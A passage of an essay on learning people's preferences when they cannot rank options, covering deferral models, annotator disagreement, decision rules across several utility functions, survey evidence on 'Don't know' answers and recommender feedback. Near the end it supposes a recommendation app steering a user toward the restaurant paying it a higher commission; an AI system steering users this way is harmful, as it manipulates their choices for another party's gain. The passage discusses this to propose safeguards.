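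Gerasimou's power logit model explains why adding options can make people either more or less likely to defer. In his example with p = 2, a person choosing between options worth 10 and 0.1 defers 2 percent of the time. Adding an option worth 9.9 raises this to 50.5 percent, because she now has two similarly good options. Adding another worth 100 lowers it to 29 percent, because one option stands out. A model that gives deferral a fixed value cannot produce the increase, because in such a model adding options always makes deferral less likely.

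But in the power logit, deferral is a sign that the options are close in value, as the middle grade is in Afsharrad and colleagues' model. Suppose the raise makes A+ worth 10 percent more than A. With p = 2, the model predicts that the job-seeker will defer 49.9 percent of the time when choosing between the same law-firm job with and without the raise, although she would actually take the raise without hesitation. The model describes how often people defer, but it cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability.

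Gerasimou tested the power logit on 58 people who had rated 100 popular films and then chosen between films in 100 pairs, with the option to defer. He compared it with three other models, including a standard one that gives deferral a fixed value. The standard model fitted best on 75 of the 100 pairs by one common criterion and on 60 by another. The power logit predicted 42 percent of the choices correctly, compared with 36 percent for the standard model. But when he predicted each pair from the other 99, the standard model did better on 68 pairs and the power logit on 17. Many people probably deferred because they did not want to see either film, and a learner that treated every deferral as indecision would misread them.

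### One undecided person or two who disagree

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, which creates another ambiguity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, meaning anything that influences people's comparisons but is missing from the learner's data, such as who is answering. They showed that standard preference learning then combines people's views much like a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats. They proposed estimating a range of scores for each option instead of one, which at least makes it possible to detect where a single score hides disagreement.

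Developers cannot tell from pooled votes whether an even split comes from people who disagree or from people who are each undecided, and the two cases call for different responses. If people disagree, a system can find out who is asking and give that person the kind of answer they like, but this does not help when the person cannot rank the answers. To tell the cases apart, developers would have to record which annotator gave each vote, show some pairs to the same annotator twice, and include "I can't say" as an option.

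*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) draws part of this distinction. It separates ties from disagreement between annotators and argues that ties are not noise. But it defines a tie as indifference or equal valuation and then attributes ties partly to incomparable options, so one label again covers both indifference and incomparability.

### Choosing with several utility functions

Suppose an assistant has learned that the job-seeker, who works at the museum, has two utility functions. One gives most weight to pay and the other to interesting work. She also has an offer from a university archive. The last column gives each job's largest regret, the most by which it falls short of the best available job under either function.

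| Job | Pay-focused | Interest-focused | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm, improved offer | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Law firm, original offer | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Museum (current job) | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| University archive | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The assistant can rule out the original law-firm offer, because the improved one is better under both functions. Unanimity cannot narrow the choice any further, and the usual rules for finishing the job disagree:

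- Minimax regret, which picks the job with the smallest largest regret, selects the archive.
- Keeping the status quo leaves her at the museum.
- Averaging the two functions selects the law firm, with 6 points to 5.5 for each of the others.
- Keeping only jobs that are best under at least one function, a rule Benavoli and colleagues also consider, leaves the law firm and the museum but excludes the archive.

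Minimax regret protects her from a choice that looks terrible by one of her own standards, but it treats points on the two functions as comparable. If we multiply every interest-focused score by three, that function still ranks the jobs in the same order, but the rule now selects the museum. Averaging depends on the scales in the same way. Adding a job she will not take can also change which job minimax regret selects. If a bank offers her a job worth 18 and 0 on the original scales, the rule switches from the archive to the law firm.

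Keeping the status quo needs no common scale, and it suits decisions that are hard to reverse. If the assistant resigns from the museum on her behalf, she may be unable to return. But the rule can't settle the choice for someone without a job, and it could keep her at the museum for years only because she started there.

The assistant could also ask her. Suppose there is a probability q that she has settled on one of the two functions, with equal chances for each, and that being asked a question is as bad for her as losing 1 point. If she has settled, she names her best job, which is worth 9.5 points on average. If she has not, she answers that she cannot say, and the assistant falls back on the law firm, which is worth 6 on average. Asking therefore raises the expected value of the job by 3.5q points, which exceeds the 1 point lost if q is above 29 percent. This calculation again averages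 the functions, but it shows why an assistant should not keep repeating the question. Each time she answers that she cannot say, it becomes less likely that she has a settled preference and that asking again will help. A question about something that might change her mind, such as whether she has ever lived abroad, could be more useful.

Benavoli and colleagues show that, in their model with a single utility function, an assistant that is certain of the person's utilities never asks her anything if each message carries a penalty, even when she makes no mistakes. They conclude that someone who values supervising the assistant should not penalize it for sending messages.

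The assistant's remaining option is to return the choice to the job-seeker. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, when people can answer that options are incomparable, leaving the decision to a person who makes no mistakes is never dominated by acting or doing nothing. But acting may be undominated too, in which case their theory does not determine what the assistant should do. The job-seeker may also have turned to the assistant because she could not decide, and might welcome having someone else to share the blame.

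How much this matters depends on the decision. If the assistant is choosing a film for the evening, any undominated option will do and asking her would be a nuisance. If it is about to accept a job for her, it should drop the dominated offer, show her the other three, explain how they differ and change nothing until she answers. It could also ask her beforehand which rule to follow when she cannot decide, so that she chooses how her preference is completed.

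### When people misuse the answer

This assumes that people answer "cannot say" when, and only when, they cannot rank the options. They might instead use it to save effort. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, looked for signs of this in a survey of 2,050 Dutch adults. Each person answered up to ten questions comparing her own life with one in which she had perfect health and social relations but less money. The first question offered half her income, and each later question raised or lowered the amount based on her previous answer. At some point, 26 percent of people answered "Don't know".

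People took longer over questions that ended in "Don't know", and those who felt that the survey had made them think gave this answer more often. Neither result suggests laziness. But "Don't know" also ended the series, so bored people had a reason to choose it, and people who found the questions unclear were more likely to give that answer. Some people who put off choosing between lotteries also seem to have been avoiding arithmetic. A learner can reduce the temptation to answer "cannot say" by following it with another question of the same length, such as whether the person lacks information, finds the question unclear or is torn between two considerations. Only being torn between considerations supports adding a second utility function.

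Conversely, people may give a definite answer without having a ranking. Leaving unranked questions out of the estimate, as Nielsen and Rigotti's payment rule did, does not correct such answers. A learner could instead repeat a few important pairs. If the person reverses a choice, the learner could then show them both original options and an improved version of one. If the improvement does not settle the choice, the learner should keep utility functions that support each answer. This takes several questions per pair, so it makes sense only where a wrong ranking would do real harm.

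### Completing the ranking anyway

A system that must act will complete the ranking somehow, possibly by a rule that no one chose. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked language models which of two bundles of items someone would prefer, given only a preference over the single items, which does not determine the answer. For every model and type of preference tested, at least 80 percent of the answers compared the bundles by their highest-ranked items first. The models did this even when one bundle held a single highly ranked item and the other held several lower-ranked ones. A person might well prefer her second, third and fourth favourite films to her favourite alone, and her ranking of the single films does not rule this out.

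Burone and Decancq argue that no completion is neutral. They express each person's well-being as an equivalent income, the income that would be exactly as good as her present life if she also had perfect health and social relations. If her preference is incomplete, this is a range instead of a single sum. They prove that any measure satisfying four axioms must have the form

well-being = (1 − a) × lower end + a × upper end,

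where a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Nothing in the axioms determines a.

Suppose a woman earns €2,000 a month. She would prefer perfect health and social relations with €1,000 to her present life, but answers "Don't know" when the sum is €500. Her equivalent income then lies between €0 and €1,000. A man's answers put his at €600. She counts as worse off than him if a, the weight on the top of her range, is below 0.6, and better off if it is above, so whoever sets the weight decides which of them gets help first.

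In the survey, fewer than half of the people in the worst-off tenth by the lower ends of their ranges were also in it by the upper ends. Of those placed there by the lower ends, 65 percent had answered "Don't know", and the group's average income was €1,606 a month, not far below the whole sample's €1,798. Of those placed there by the upper ends, 20 percent had answered "Don't know", and the average income was €1,075. Although it sounds cautious, using the lower ends would therefore direct help towards people who were unsure, often ahead of people who were clearly badly off.

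The survey method exaggerates this effect. The questions stopped when someone answered "Don't know", so the woman's range extends down to zero even if she would certainly reject €100. Further questions below €500 could have narrowed it. The axioms also assume much of the formula, since one requires the same fixed weight for everyone. A designer could reject that axiom and let the weight vary, but would then have to defend another way of trading off the two ends of the range. Neither objection undermines Burone and Decancq's broader point.

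The choice can often wait, however, because about 88 percent of all pairs of people in the survey come out in the same order under any weight, as long as both people get the same one. A system could act on those comparisons, try several weights on the rest and tell whoever is responsible when the answer changes. An assistant that serves one person has an easier task because it can ask her which rule she wants, whereas no one in a group being compared can settle the weight for the others.

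### Suggestions that create preferences

An assistant that recommends things affects the choices it learns from. Suppose an app suggests one of two restaurants every Friday to a woman who cannot rank them, and she accepts whatever it suggests. The app picks the first restaurant by tossing a coin and afterwards suggests whichever she has chosen more often. After ten Fridays she has eaten at the same place ten times. A Boltzmann learner will infer that she strongly prefers that restaurant, although it would have inferred the opposite if the coin had landed the other way. It cannot detect the mistake from her choices, because they are consistent.

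She may also come to prefer that restaurant because she knows the menu and the staff. The app's estimate would then be correct, but only because the app helped form the preference it recorded. Similarly, if the assistant accepts the law firm's offer and the job-seeker later keeps the status quo, each year she stays could look like further evidence that the assistant chose well.

There is little direct evidence that preference learners shape unsettled preferences in this way. The closest finding concerns the survey method that Burone and Decancq used. They cite an experiment by Burone and Leitner (2025) in which the first alternative life people saw influenced their later answers, so estimates may lean towards the income in the first question, which is half the person's own. A learner that always starts with its own best guess could similarly pull people's answers towards that guess.

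This kind of influence is hard to object to on the person's behalf, since neither restaurant is worse by her own standards. But it gives power to whoever designs the suggestions. An app could always steer her to the restaurant that pays it a higher commission without overriding any preference she has between the two.

A learner can guard against some of this by recording what it suggested along with what the person chose. Accepting a suggestion shows only that she did not consider the alternative better. The app could also suggest the other restaurant on randomly chosen Fridays. If she accepts both suggestions equally often, her choices give no reason to rank one restaurant above the other. The experiment is only a small inconvenience to her, because she can turn the suggestion down if she has a favourite.
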